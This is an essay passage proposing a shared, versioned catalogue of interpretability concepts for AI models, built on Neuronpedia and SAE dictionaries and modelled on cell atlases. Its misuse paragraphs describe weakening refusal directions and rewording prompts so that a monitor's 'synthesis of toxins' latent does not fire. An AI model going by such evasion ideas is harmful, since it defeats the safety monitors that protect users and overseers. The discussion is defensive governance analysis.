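The closest thing to CELLxGENE for AI models is Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata for about 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately. Visitors can search 50 million latents and other directions by description, or enter a text and see which ones respond most. Each latent or direction has its own linkable page, which shows the passages that activate it most, the tokens it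 promotes and how often it is active. Programs can retrieve the same information. In November 2026, the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community.

Many of the latents come from dictionaries that other groups have released. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Alibaba released Qwen Scope, and a team at Fudan University released Llama Scope. Individual researchers have contributed dictionaries for newer models, including Gemma 4. Shared software such as SAELens lets researchers load and train SAEs without writing the code again, and SAEBench provides common tests for comparing them.

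Interpretability researchers therefore already have good shared storage. In Miller and colleagues' terms, a latent on Neuronpedia has an accession number, made up of its model, dictionary and position. It often has a name too, usually an automated label, but it has no aligned name.

Suppose a search for the Golden Gate Bridge returns latents from ten dictionaries, all with similar descriptions. The descriptions don't establish that the latents represent the same concept, or which latent in Gemma 3 corresponds to one in Gemma 2. The explainer could have used the same words for different concepts, or different words for the same one.

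### Identifiers, retirement rules and metadata for concepts

A shared vocabulary would give each concept its own identifier, separate from any dictionary. An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge could have both "bridges" and "San Francisco landmarks" as parents, and could link to latents, groups of latents or neurons in particular models as evidence.

Most latents should not get a concept identifier straight away. A rule similar to the one for cell clusters would accept a concept only after it had recurred in dictionaries trained with different random seeds and in at least two models, with some evidence that it affects the models in similar ways. Concepts found in only one model could stay in a provisional list that auditors can search, because leaving them out would exclude the differences between models that auditors are looking for.

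Editors would also need a procedure for correcting mistakes. If they decided that the base64 latents for letters and for digits were one concept, they should merge the entries and keep both old numbers as pointers to the new entry. If they retired an entry because its label had failed a test, they should record the reason. Without such rules, a number cited in a 2026 paper could refer to a different concept by 2028.

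The metadata could follow the cell-atlas model closely:

| Recorded for cells | Counterpart for a latent |
|---|---|
| Donor and condition of the tissue | Exact model version, and any fine-tuning |
| How the laboratory collected and measured the cells | Layer, SAE design, dictionary size and random seed |
| Tissue | Text used to train the SAE |
| Ontology term, or a statement that none exists | Concept identifier, or a statement that none exists |
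| Reason for the label | Example passages, the explainer model and test scores |

The makers of a dictionary know nearly all of this when they release it, so recording it would take little extra work. The last row is the exception, because testing millions of labels takes a lot of compute. A catalogue could let contributors enter "not tested" there, as long as users could filter those entries out.

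### Private weights and short-lived models

The models on Neuronpedia all have public weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download one and repeat an experiment. The weights of the leading commercial models are not public. Templeton and colleagues described latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but outside researchers could not run the model to test that latent's label.

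Models also change much faster than bodies. Researchers can still study the type 2 lung cell described in 2004, but a developer may replace a model within months. If the catalogue followed the Human Reference Atlas's six-month schedule, a model could be released and withdrawn between two versions. Editors could keep up only by mapping each new model onto existing concepts automatically and reserving human review for poor matches. Entries for withdrawn models would still be worth keeping, because they would show when a concept first appeared and whether it persisted.

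Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. The passages that activate a latent can reveal a developer's training text, and the latents themselves may reveal what the developer trained the model to do. Developers also have little to gain from openness. A company that publishes a latent for deceiving users invites bad publicity that a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing. Biologists have better incentives to share, because they can find and reuse one another's data and the Cell Ontology credits by name the people who propose terms.

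A public catalogue could also help people misuse models. Wu and Che made two models refuse more harmful requests by strengthening certain directions, and someone with the weights could try weakening the same directions. A catalogue would save that person the work of finding them. This may help only a little with a well-known behaviour such as refusal, since a researcher can often derive a direction by comparing a few prompts. It would help more with a concept that is hard to find, such as an unexpected latent that controls whether a model gives dangerous technical advice.

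If the weights are private, an outsider cannot change the model's activations at all. The main danger is that a label reveals what the developer's monitors check for. An attacker who knew that a monitor relied on a latent for "synthesis of toxins" could try wordings less likely to activate it, but would largely be guessing without seeing how strongly the latent activated.

### Sharing labels while keeping weights private

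A developer could publish its latents' labels, frequencies and test scores without releasing the model. Outsiders would learn which concepts the developer had found and could ask, for example, why a latent for flattering the user was active twice as often in a new version. Investigators at different companies could refer to the same concept by number in incident reports. The labels alone would give a competitor little help in copying the model.

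However, outsiders would have to trust the labels, because they could not repeat the tests that have exposed convincing but wrong ones. They also could not tell whether the developer had left out embarrassing entries, or map the model onto a shared reference, which requires activations as well as names.

A developer could meet part of this objection by also publishing how strongly each latent responds to a fixed set of public texts. Ognev and colleagues correlate latents in different models using only such responses, so other researchers could match concepts across private models. Attackers could study the responses too, so developers could withhold the latents their monitors use and state how many they had withheld.

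An independent evaluator with temporary access could check the rest. If a random sample of 300 labels contained no wrong ones, the overall error rate would probably be below 1%. To detect omissions, the evaluator would have to draw the sample from the full dictionary, not the published list. With such checks, publishing labels seems worthwhile even if the weights stay private, but an unchecked list would show mainly what the developer was willing to disclose.

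### Who could host a concept catalogue

In biology, CELLxGENE stores data, the Cell Ontology's editors maintain the terms, and groups of organ specialists judge difficult cases. The same division of work would suit a concept catalogue, because no single organisation is well placed to do all three.

Neuronpedia is the obvious place to store entries for open models. It already has the data and the users, and because its code is public, another group could take over if it closed. Its supporters include philanthropic funds and Anthropic, so a catalogue used to judge Anthropic's models would need editors whom Anthropic did not pay or appoint.

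Those editors could work at universities, much as the Cell Ontology's editors work at several institutions and are funded by several projects. They would not need access to private weights to define concepts, merge duplicates or publish new versions. Specialists in areas such as computer security, medicine or law could review the entries in their fields, where a general explainer is most likely to miss a distinction.

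For private models, a government institute or an independent evaluator could hold the full entries under a confidentiality agreement and publish the parts it judged safe. An association of AI companies would probably get access more easily, but its members would decide how much to reveal about themselves. Whoever takes on the work would need funding to maintain the catalogue as well as build it, since the Cell Ontology's editors are still correcting definitions more than 20 years after its first release.
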